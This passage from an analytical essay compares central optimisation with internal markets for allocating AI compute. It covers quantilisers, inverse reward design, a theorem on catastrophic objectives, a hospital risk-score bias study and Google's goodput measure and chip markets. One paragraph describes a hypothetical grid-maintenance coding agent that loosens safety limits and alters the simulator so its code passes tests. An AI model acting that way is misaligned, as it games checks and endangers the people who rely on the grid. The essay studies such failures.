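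| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 | −0.005 |

The best q here is about 0.14. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the score by less than 5% but increases the possible harm tenfold. However, the owner sees only the score, and finding the best q requires an estimate of the hidden harm. *Embedded Agency* therefore warns that lowering q can seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

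Taylor also proved that no other rule can achieve a higher expected score under the same cap on how much more likely it makes any action. *When to use quantilization* explains that the argument depends heavily on the assumption that hidden effects can only be harmful. If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefit is not, the owner might as well maximise. If both can be enormous, only imitating ordinary behaviour gives any guarantee. For example, one ordinary action might do 1,000 units of hidden good and another 1,000 of hidden harm. These effects cancel out in ordinary behaviour, but the top half of the ranking may contain only the harmful action.

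In the comments under *When to use quantilization*, a reader compares the idea to paying teachers by test scores. With a pass mark instead of a sliding bonus, good teachers who care about their pupils could expect to pass without drilling them for the test, while bad teachers would still drill. A reply points out that the comparison has a gap, because Taylor's bound concerns an owner who picks from a fixed set of actions with limited hidden harm. Teachers who know the pass mark can change what they do, and the bound does not limit how far they will go.

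### Aiming for an acceptable range

A quantiliser still ranks actions by a flawed objective. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project that tries to do without such an objective. Its agents have an aspiration, which is a range of acceptable results, and don't try to do better once they expect to land within it.

A household budget shows why this might help. An agent shops for a household with £1,000 a month to spend on food and medicine. If f is the share spent on food and m the share spent on medicine, the household's satisfaction is 3 ln f + 1 ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra pound spent on a good adds less than the last, and going without either good is intolerable. The best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, 3 to 1, with £750 for food and £250 for medicine.

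An agent with the wrong weights divides the money in proportion to them. Suppose it gives medicine a weight of 0.3 when the true weight is 1. It spends £91 on medicine, and the household is as badly off as if it had lost 10% of its income and spent the rest in the best proportions. If the agent's weight is 0.03, the loss is equivalent to 45% of income, and if it is 0.003, to 69%. If the agent gives medicine no weight, it spends the whole £1,000 on food, and the household is as badly off as if it had lost all its income. In general, the loss in satisfaction is the sum, over all goods, of the true weight times ln(best share / chosen share), which grows without limit as any chosen share approaches zero.

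Now suppose the household tells the agent that spending between £600 and £800 on food is acceptable. The agent doesn't know about medicine, but it stops somewhere in that range, and the household spends the rest on medicine. The household's loss is then never worse than losing 5% of its income. This agent does better than the maximiser because it leaves some money unspent. The range must be sensible, since an agent with a range of £980 to £1,000 would do almost as much damage as the maximiser.

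Stopping short gives worse results when the estimates are good. An agent with the right weights should maximise, and in simulations of this kind of shopping problem, choosing the plan with the highest estimated satisfaction works best on average until the errors in the weights become large.

A modest aim doesn't guarantee modest methods either. An agent told to buy £600 of food might take extreme steps to be certain of getting it. It might also build or hire a maximiser, because that is a very effective way to get an acceptable result. According to MIRI, a quantiliser can avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is rare in its base distribution. It may not be rare in a compute cluster, where engineers routinely hand scheduling to a solver. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds other agents.

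### Treating the formula as evidence

Another proposal, inverse reward design, keeps the written objective but changes how the program interprets it. The program assumes that its designers chose the formula because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. It then asks which true goals would have led them to write it:

P(goal | formula) ∝ P(formula | goal, situations considered) × P(goal).

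The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose a company gives a program the goal "maximise training runs" on a cluster that only trains models, and later uses the same program on a cluster that also serves customers. An owner who cared about customers would have written the same goal for the first cluster as one who didn't, so the goal doesn't show whether the owner cares about them. On the second cluster, the program can do 50 training runs and end the service, or do 20 and keep it. Each training run is worth 3. If the owner does care about customers, ending the service subtracts 500 from the total.

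| Plan | Value if customers don't matter | Value if they do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs, no service | 150 | −350 |
| 20 runs, service continues | 60 | 60 |

A program that takes the formula literally ends the service. One that gives the two goals equal probability calculates an expected value of −100 for ending the service and 60 for keeping it, so it keeps the service. Keeping the service is better whenever the probability that customers matter is above 18%. The program could also ask the owner, which would lose much less value than guessing wrong.

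The program is cautious only in situations that differ from those its designers considered, so this approach reduces performance less than a general limit on optimisation would. But the program needs a list of possible goals, and if none of them gives weight to customers, it will end the service without any caution.

### How long a safe objective would have to be

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information an owner would have to put into a longer formula to avoid these problems. In their model, a designer fixes an objective before the agent learns about its surroundings. They call the objective consequentialist because it scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

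They call a result catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold, set somewhere between the values expected from two hypothetical robots. The first runs a random control program and will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is superintelligent and skilfully pursues a random objective, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

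To stay above the threshold v, the objective must contain at least D/a bits of information about the designer's true preferences, where

D = v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e)).

Here e is roughly the value that comes from pursuing a random objective, with an allowance for its variability. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these probabilities.

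An objective can be pictured as a ranked list of outcomes. The agent goes down the list and produces the first outcome it can reach, so that outcome needs to be safe, but the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be reachable. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent will go through about a million entries before it finds one, and the designer has to make sure all of them are safe.

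Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its objective is to minimise power cuts while passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator to make the code pass. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout, whereas an agent that did nothing or acted at random would have left it about as safe as before. The designers could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but they couldn't list every possible trick in advance.

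The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It treats the true value of each outcome as independent of the others, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, and redefines *a* in terms of reaching a cluster instead of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that clusters may be just as hard to reach as single outcomes, but they assume that an agent that can reach one outcome in a cluster can reach all of them. That seems doubtful for a broad cluster such as "the grid works and nothing else has changed", which an agent could nearly always reach by leaving things alone.

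Their estimate of the objective's size also seems too high. They suggest that specifying one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer would need millions or billions of them. But picking out some safe outcome takes far fewer bits than describing it completely. If v is 0.5, e is one in a million and a is one in a billion, D is about 9 and the objective needs about 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte. That is small for a file but a huge amount to collect from people who choose between pairs of outcomes, a common way to train AI models, because each choice supplies at most one bit. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on how rare safe outcomes are and where the information comes from.

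Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited capability can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. For any positive number of bits, however small, some objective with no more than that much information will do better than ignorance, as long as the agent pursues it gently enough. In the proof, a penalty keeps the agent close to the plans that would have looked best without any information. Some of those plans are better than others, and a slightly informative objective shifts the agent toward the better ones without leading it to extreme plans. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and limit exist, but it doesn't give a method for finding them or guarantee that a limit will make a company's existing objective better than ignorance.

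The model also describes an agent that keeps maximising its objective after it has learned about the world. Developers, however, usually stop training early and release a system that no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems behave as if they were maximising something. They suggest continually updating the objective, using feedback on the agent's actions and having the agent ask questions when it is unsure, but they have not yet worked out when this would prevent catastrophe.

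### The price of restraint

The cap that makes a quantiliser safer also makes it less inventive. If a manager would think of a brilliant schedule once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 will find it at most once in 1,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about AI models that imitate good people. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people's ordinary actions rarely lead to either. This loss of inventiveness matters less for a cluster scheduler, which can usually make do with a good ordinary plan, than for a system meant to make discoveries.

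Ordinary behaviour also has to be fairly safe, because the bound on harm is a multiple of the harm that ordinary behaviour causes. If a company's engineers already run a lot of filler, the top tenth of their schedules by occupancy will contain even more of it. The bound also weakens when choices are repeated. A quantiliser that makes three successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10³ = 1,000 times as likely as it would ordinarily be, so harm that takes three unusual steps is much less well controlled. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Building a quantiliser is also an unsolved problem, according to an author's reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter.

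*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. In the mathematical results it draws on, that point depends on whether extreme errors in the proxy are more common than extreme values of the goal. Suppose one research forecast in 1,000 contains a typing error that adds 1,000 points, while true values never exceed 100. A company choosing ten proposals from 200 will probably see no such errors. If it chooses ten from 100,000, about 100 will contain the error, and all ten winners will be among them. The company is then in effect choosing ten from about 100 random proposals, so on average it will do slightly worse than when it chose from 200.

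Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or using models with less capacity. But if we can't tell when further optimisation becomes harmful, we don't know how large the margin should be, and a cautious owner may give up most of the benefit for protection that wasn't needed. Their argument is strongest where the harm would be irreversible, as they think loss of control over AI would be. For a scheduler whose mistakes an engineer can undo the next morning, it is better to increase optimisation gradually and monitor the results.

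Competition makes restraint harder to maintain. Maier and colleagues note that leading AI companies pursue more autonomous systems for their economic, scientific and military potential. In the quantiliser example, a company that sets q at 0.1 scores 0.95 and a rival that sets it at 0.01 scores 0.995. Customers can see that difference, but they can't see that the rival may be doing ten times as much harm. If the harm falls on outsiders, the rival loses nothing from it either. This is a smaller problem within one company, because the owner can set the same limit for every team. Between companies or countries, restraint needs an agreement or a law, and a way to check how hard each one is optimising.

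## Can the right measure be chosen in advance?

Central computation depends on somebody writing down a good measure before the program allocates anything. Executives can argue about the weights in a linear program because the formula states them openly, but it is harder to notice that the formula weighs the wrong quantity. Most failed targets are little help in studying this problem, because once people have gamed a measure, it is difficult to tell whether it was good to begin with. In two cases, the measure misled people without anyone gaming it. American hospitals offered extra care based on patients' predicted costs, and operators of AI chips judged their fleets by how many chips were busy.

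### Who got extra care

Many American health systems run care management programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This care is expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest.

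The software read a year of insurance claims for each patient, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, and predicted what the patient's care would cost the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared each score with the patient's health in the year it was supposed to predict, mainly by counting active chronic illnesses. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, a gap of 26%. Counting diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, but blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that, at any given score, Black patients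 had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia.

The software predicted costs well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, actual costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so checking the predictions only against spending would have revealed almost nothing wrong. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, but that test could not show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

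### Why equal costs hid unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic, time off work or childcare. Trust also matters. In an experiment the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Black patients' care also involved less spending on specialists and planned surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that patients who cost the same did not have the same level of need.

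Suppose each chronic illness leads to $8,000 of care a year for patients who can easily get it and $6,400 for patients who can't. A predicted cost of $32,000 then means four illnesses in the first group and five in the second. More accurate predictions would reproduce this gap more closely. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't remove the gap either, because it is in the quantity the program predicts.

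To show the size of the problem, the researchers simulated closing the gap in illness by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it doesn't predict what a better program would do. The simulation used illness counts that nobody could know in advance, and it left out the sicker white patients who were also below the cutoff.

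A second experiment is more useful for choosing a measure. The researchers trained three new programs on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, and looked at the 3% of patients each program scored highest.

| What the program predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
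| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. Predicting illness instead of total cost raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%.

Care management is partly meant to save money, but it does so by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about its budget should therefore have predicted avoidable costs. The table shows that even the program that predicted illness did almost as well on avoidable costs as the one that predicted total cost, which weakens any defence of the manufacturer based on saving money.

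Selecting patients by total cost was still much better than using a lottery. Patients picked by lottery would have had about 3% of the chronic illnesses, while those picked by the cost program had 10.5% and those picked by the illness program had 14.8%. The cost program achieved nearly two-thirds of the illness program's improvement over a lottery. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to show that maximising a proxy can leave things better or worse than before, depending on the starting position.

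Doctors made the final decision for most candidates, but they did not fix the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the highest predicted number of illnesses from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. The paper describes doctors as correcting a small part of the bias, although the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant in its own test.

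### What changed after the study

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the program. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to develop the change further for a future version, so the 2019 figures describe the program as it was then and can't be used to judge what hospitals use now.

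Later researchers have used the case to test other repairs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects who gets care when the target is a flawed proxy. An input can improve a prediction of cost while worsening a prediction of need. For example, the distance from a patient's home to the nearest clinic may predict spending much better than it predicts illness.

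A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tried to find the bad target automatically. It applied a method called AEquity to 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that this was enough to identify which of three outcomes was least distorted by race. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital could run the check on a small sample of patients before buying a program. But the three outcomes were total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues had already compared. The method helps to choose among candidate measures, so somebody still has to propose a good one.

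In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services published a rule in the Federal Register (2024) with a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*, the rule prohibits health care providers and certain other organisations from using such tools to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, among other grounds. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the other provisions remain in force, according to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026).

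The department has also issued a rule ending its use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, as KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes. Disparate impact is the principle that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The cost-based program is a clear example, since it didn't use race and its designers had an ordinary business reason for choosing cost. Without this principle, regulators may find it harder to act against future programs with the same flaw.

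### What a busy chip is doing

The second case comes from Google, which runs thousands of its own AI chips for internal work. Operators of such fleets have traditionally tracked occupancy. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2026), Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues argue that occupancy is a poor measure of productivity, because a chip counts as occupied even while it waits for data, runs badly written code or repeats work lost in a crash. They propose a three-part measure called ML Productivity Goodput.

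Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's total chip-time during which jobs have all the chips they need. Suppose a training run needs 64 chips and has received 60. Occupancy counts the 60 chips as busy, but scheduling goodput counts none of them, because the run can't start without the other four.

Runtime goodput is the share of that time spent on progress the job has saved. Training programs periodically store a copy of their work, called a checkpoint, so they can resume after a failure. If a run saves a checkpoint after four hours and crashes after seven, the last three hours don't count. Time that chips spend starting up or waiting for data doesn't count either.

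Program goodput compares a program's ideal running time with its actual running time. The ideal time is the amount of arithmetic in the program divided by the chips' top speed. Google counts the arithmetic before the compiler, which translates the model into chip instructions, changes the program. An older method scored each operation separately, so it could give a program a lower score when the compiler merged two operations, even though the merge made the whole program faster.

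The paper multiplies the three parts, which makes sense because each is a fraction of what the previous one leaves. For example, a fleet of 100 chips with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 over ten hours has an overall score of 0.36.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Fraction of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The fleet's total capacity | 1,000 | |
| Jobs have every chip they need | 900 | 0.9 |
| Jobs make progress and save it | 720 | 0.8 |
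| Ideal time for that progress | 360 | 0.5 |

The product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. This fleet looks at least 90% busy, but perfectly efficient programs could have done the same work with 36% of its capacity. A manager who watches only occupancy would try to fill the last 10%, but even perfect scheduling would raise the product only to 0.40, whereas raising program goodput from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise it to 0.43. For the same reason, if occupancy goes up after a company introduces an internal market for chips, the company can't yet conclude that it is getting more work done.

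### What Google found with it

Scheduling was the smallest problem. Wongpanich and colleagues report scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size, after careful tuning of the rules for interrupting one job to make room for another. Goodput was highest for the largest and smallest jobs because the scheduler mostly interrupts medium-sized ones. Interrupting a huge job wastes a lot of start-up time, and small jobs finish quickly or are easy to fit in elsewhere.

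To improve runtime goodput, Google moved jobs to a newer system for coordinating many chips, saved checkpoints without pausing the chips, and prepared programs beforehand on cheaper processors. Google also split the figures by type of work and found that runtime goodput had fallen over a few months for jobs that run a finished model on large batches of data, which an average would have hidden. These models had grown too big for one chip, so the chips spent more time waiting for data from each other.

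Google's engineers saw from program goodput that many of the most expensive jobs were waiting for chips to exchange results. They rearranged the work so that chips could calculate during the exchange, which increased the work done per hour by up to 38%. They also run a program that continuously adjusts the compiler's settings for about 70% of the chips used for training.

These results show that engineers can use the measure to find waste. They are weaker evidence of how much work Google gained overall, because the paper gives no combined score for the fleet before and after the changes and doesn't compare it with a similar fleet that didn't use the measure. The engineers had described the method for overlapping calculation and communication in 2022, so the new measure may not have led to it. Most of the paper's authors work or used to work at Google, and outsiders can't check the fleet data.

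### What goodput leaves out

ML Productivity Goodput catches some of the filler that occupancy misses. A forgotten session that holds a chip overnight makes no progress, so it lowers the score. But a pointless test that runs efficiently and saves its results scores as high as an experiment that leads to a discovery. The paper criticises older measures for ignoring whether a calculation contributes to the desired output, but its own measure counts progress up to the saved checkpoint whether or not anyone wants the resulting model.

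The definition of program goodput also lets worse code score higher. Suppose an efficient program ideally takes one hour but actually takes two, so it scores 0.5. A careless programmer writes the same program with every calculation duplicated, which raises the ideal time to two hours. If the compiler removes the duplicates, the program still takes two hours but scores 1. The paper gives no sign that anyone at Google does this, but a company that judged teams by program goodput would be rewarding them for bad code.

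The measure also counts a deliberately idle chip as waste. Wongpanich and colleagues say that operators may hold some machines back so that urgent jobs can start quickly. Those machines lower scheduling goodput, so a program designed to maximise the score could raise it by putting them to work. The score leaves out the value of this reserve, just as a formula that counts only training runs leaves out serving units.

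### How the errors came to light

In both cases someone compared the measure with a second one that did not depend on it. The hospital researchers used illness counts and blood tests to check a program that predicted spending. Google used checkpoints and arithmetic to check the scheduler's record of which chips were busy.

Both comparisons also needed data that outsiders rarely get. Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records, while most companies keep the workings of such programs private. With only the scores and the costs, the researchers would have concluded that the program treated both groups alike. But access alone wasn't enough. The manufacturer had data on millions of patients, and it confirmed the bias after outsiders told it what to compare.

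The two measures failed for different reasons. Cost is what Neth calls a correlated proxy, because it is distinct from the goal but usually changes with it. An owner can test such a proxy by checking whether that relationship holds in every group of people the proxy will affect. The hospitals found a better measure of their goal. Goodput is closer to what Neth calls a subset proxy, which includes only some of what matters. Google has so far found only a better measure of computing, and checking goodput against more chip data won't reveal the value of the research, because none of that data records that value.

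Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends drawing a diagram of what causes what before building a program. For the hospitals, the diagram would have shown that both illness and access to care affect cost, which is a clear reason not to use cost to measure illness. Kusner and Loftus add that data alone usually can't establish which diagram is right, so the method depends on people who know the field.

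The hospital case is somewhat encouraging for supporters of central computation, because the error was foreseeable and changing the target removed most of it without new mathematics. An owner who lists several candidate measures, tests them against an independent one before using any, and repeats the test later has a good chance of avoiding this kind of mistake. Judging by these cases, an owner who picks one sensible measure and then checks only how well the program maximises it has a much worse chance.

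Better experiments could settle more of the dispute. A health system could divide its places at random among patients chosen by total cost, by avoidable cost and by illness, and measure how much each group's health improves compared with similar patients who get no extra care. That would also test the assumption behind all three targets that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. The 2019 study compared who would be chosen but did not measure how much the care helped them. A company with a chip fleet could ask reviewers who haven't seen the goodput scores to judge the value of a random sample of jobs a year after they finished, then check whether the high-scoring jobs were worth more.

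To show how often a measure chosen in advance holds up, enough owners would have to record their choice before seeing the results. Two famous corrections can't provide that rate, partly because nobody has a reason to write a paper about a measure that works.

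## Do prices avoid the problem of targets or move it into budgets?

If a company gives each team a budget of credits and lets the teams bid for chips, nobody at the centre has to define useful work, because each team decides what a chip is worth to it. A supporter of prices could therefore say that the hospitals went wrong by trying to choose a measure at all. Google has built markets of this kind for its own computers, and American food banks have used one since 2005 to share out donated food. Both seem to have got better allocations this way, but someone first had to decide how much each bidder could spend.

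### Google's first auctions

In the late 2000s some of Google's computer clusters were crowded while others had room to spare. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment that gave engineering teams budget dollars and let them trade quotas for processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters. The team that runs a program knows best how much engineering work it would take to move it to another cluster, which is the sort of local knowledge that Hayek thought a planner could not collect.

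Each team listed the bundles it would accept, such as 100 processors with their memory in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. A program then ran a clock auction, a version of Lange's trial and error in which prices start low and only rise. Once demand fitted supply, every winner in a cluster paid the same price per unit. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the calculation took a few minutes. Many sets of prices can balance supply and demand, and the method doesn't search for the best one.

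Google started the bidding for each resource at a reserve price, which was the resource's cost multiplied by a weight that rose with the cluster's utilisation. Suppose a processor costs 1, and the weight is 2 in a crowded cluster and 0.5 in a quiet one. A team that needs 100 processors must pay at least 200 in the crowded cluster or 50 in the quiet one. At those prices, a team in the crowded cluster should move if the engineering work needed to do so costs less than 150.

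Google ran six auctions over several months. Most bids were for resources in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold their quotas in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a heavy premium to keep growing where they were, which suggests that moving would have cost them more. A manager who ordered teams to move would have had to guess which teams could do so easily.

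The reserve prices pushed teams in this direction, so the moves show that teams respond to prices, but not that the new arrangement was worth the engineering time. Stokely and colleagues, reporting on their own company's experiment, say that utilisation improved significantly but give no overall figure. Google's operators had also chosen the weights to even out utilisation, so the prices contained a central objective from the start, and utilisation has much the same faults as occupancy.

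Teams quickly learned to bid close to the market price. Over three of the auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9% to 0.1%. These bids probably reflect what teams expected to pay more than what the resources were worth to them. Some teams also discovered arbitrage, buying where resources were cheap and selling where they were expensive. This can be useful because it moves resources towards shortages, but a team that profits from it can outbid others without doing more valuable work. According to Stokely and colleagues, this behaviour led Google to design a more robust budgeting process to discourage hoarding and overestimating.

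### A market that clears every minute

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's current market is far larger, allocating several hundred thousand AI chips for training models, a double-digit percentage of the company's AI fleet. Managers still decide how much each part of the company can spend, so the market doesn't contradict former researchers' complaints that Google's leadership wouldn't give them enough computing power.

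In the older arrangement, which Google still uses for some chips, administrators divide chips among business units and teams every three or six months. The supply can change within hours, because new hardware arrives daily and a surge in customer traffic can take chips away from training. Engineers' needs also jump before a demonstration or a conference deadline. In the Quota Marketplace, administrators distribute purchasing power instead, and a program allocates chips based on it about once a minute.

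Administrators set purchasing power at two levels. Company administrators give each business unit a market weight, W, and the unit's own administrators give its teams an income of credits. If the unit issues C credits an hour, each credit is worth W/C in a common currency. For a unit with a weight of 60, each credit is worth 0.2 if the unit issues 300 an hour and 0.1 if it issues 600. Issuing more credits therefore doesn't increase the unit's total purchasing power, but the unit can change how its teams share it.

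Engineers rarely type in bids. They start a job as before and place it in their team's queue. An automated bidder works down the queue, estimates each job's cost and adds up a bid for the team. A team can set the most it will pay for a particular job, and a cap tied to its income limits how much it can bid in total. Most people keep the default settings.

Another rule limits bids to what a team could keep paying for 120 minutes. A team with 600 credits and no new income can therefore spend at most 300 credits an hour. Without this rule, a team could spend its whole balance in a single minute, drive up the price and then stop bidding. The rule also keeps bids steady between account updates, which happen every five minutes.

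In each round, a team receives the number of chips it wants or the number its bid can pay for, whichever is smaller:

chips = min(demand, bid / price).

The program looks for the lowest price at which the teams' purchases don't exceed the supply of chips. For example, two teams might share a pool of 100 chips. Team A bids 60 credits and wants 100 chips, and team B bids 40 credits and wants 20. At a price of 1 credit per chip, A gets 60 chips and B gets 20, which leaves 20 idle. At 0.75 credits per chip, A's 60 credits buy 80 chips and B still takes only 20, so all 100 are used. B pays 15 credits and keeps the other 25.

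If B suddenly wants 100 chips as well, both teams are limited by their bids. The price rises to 1, and A gets 60 chips and B gets 40. A gives up 20 chips without knowing anything about B's work, much as Hayek's tin users economise without knowing why tin has become scarce.

Real clearing is less tidy, because some business units own chips that they bought before the market existed. A unit that uses s chips of its own and buys z more at a market price p charges its teams

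p × z / (s + z).

If it owns 50 chips and buys 50 at a price of 1, its teams pay 0.5. They may then run a job worth 0.6 per chip while a team elsewhere lacks chips for a job worth 0.9. Sivan and colleagues describe this supply as a legacy arrangement and leave it out of their proofs, but with it the same chip can have different prices in different parts of the company.

The program also assumes that chips can be divided in any proportion, although a training run may need 64 chips connected as a cube. In about 1% of cases, the system has to interrupt jobs because a team has enough quota but the free chips don't form the right shape. In about 10%, the company has the chips somewhere, but jobs must compete for them at a particular location. Google could run a separate market at each site, but small markets had unstable prices. Since the market doesn't guarantee anyone a fixed number of chips,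 it suits experiments that can wait or restart. Weitzman's fixed quantity is better for a large run with a deadline.

### What the occupancy figures show

Sivan and colleagues compared one popular chip type in a market pool and a conventional pool, each containing hundreds of thousands of chips. They separated prioritised use, in which a job has a claim to its chips, from opportunistic use, in which a job takes whatever chips are free.

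| | Market pool | Conventional pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average occupancy | 93% | 75% |
| Opportunistic use | 5.67% | 33.5% |
| Prioritised use (the difference) | about 87% | about 42% |

Neither teams nor chips were randomly assigned to the two pools, so the market's pool may have contained more of the flexible work that fills gaps easily. The people who built the market also wrote the paper. The categories favour the market too, because a job that wins chips by bidding counts as prioritised even if the same job would have run opportunistically in the other pool. The fall in opportunistic use therefore shows that more work passed through the company's ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking was right.

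Google's own goodput research found occupancy to be an inadequate measure. Unlike an occupancy target, a market gives teams a reason to stop filler, because a forgotten session uses up credits they could spend on something else. But a team with more credits than it can use well has little reason to look for waste. Sivan and colleagues also don't measure what the extra occupied chips achieved.

The evidence on new hardware is more persuasive, because the price provides a visible explanation for what happened. When both pools received a new type of chip at the same time, occupancy in the market pool rose almost as fast as supply, while the conventional pool lagged well behind. Google hadn't made a broad announcement, and engineers either saw the low price or heard about it from colleagues. Engineers had to adapt their programs for another new chip, so its price started very low, then rose until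 it almost matched that of a comparable older chip.

The market could also use chips that Google was holding in reserve for customer traffic or had received before their official delivery date. Google can lend these chips out because it can take them back within minutes. Over ten weeks, these chips increased the market's capacity by at least about 25%. A fast central assignment system might have done the same, so some of this gain may come from speed rather than prices.

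### Why hours on a chip are a poor currency

A company could avoid prices by giving teams a budget of chip-hours. The best-known scheme like this is *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023), designed for users whose needs vary over time. Each user has a fair share of the resource, part of which is guaranteed. A user who needs less than the guaranteed part donates the rest and earns a credit whenever someone borrows a donated unit. Borrowing one unit for one period always uses one credit. Users also receive some free credits, and when too many want to borrow, the system prioritises them to even out what they have received over time.

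In tests on records of real computing demand, Karma matched the average performance of a common method that shares resources equally in each period, and reduced the disparity between users by a factor of up to about 2.4. Users also can't get more in total by exaggerating their needs. These results are good if an hour of computing is worth the same to a user whenever it comes, but for training jobs it often isn't. An hour before a deadline may be worth ten hours the week after.

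Sivan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which two teams share two chips for two days. Team A values a chip at 1 on the first day and 0.1 on the second, and team B has the opposite values. A scheme based only on how many chips each team wants treats their requests as identical and gives each team one chip a day, worth 1.1 to that team over the two days. If A had both chips on the first day and B had both on the second, each team would get a value of 2.

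Teams might try to help themselves by asking for chips only when they need them most, but this can leave chips idle. Suppose team A values a chip at 0.4 on the first day and 1 on the second, while team B values one at 0 on the first day and 1 on the second. Under a rule that gives strict priority to whoever has used less, if A took both chips on the first day, it would gain 0.8 but lose its chip on the second day, which is worth 1. So A asks for nothing on the first day, and two chips it could have used sit idle.

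Prices can solve this by making chips cheaper on the first day. If each team starts with two credits and treats prices as beyond its control, the clearing prices are about 0.57 credits per chip on the first day and 1.43 on the second. A buys both chips on the first day and has enough left for 0.6 of a chip on the second. B buys the other 1.4.

| Rule | A's chips on day 1 | A's chips on day 2 | B's chips on day 2 | Value to A | Value to B |
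|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority to whoever has used less | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Market, both teams take prices as given | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Market, A exploits its position | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

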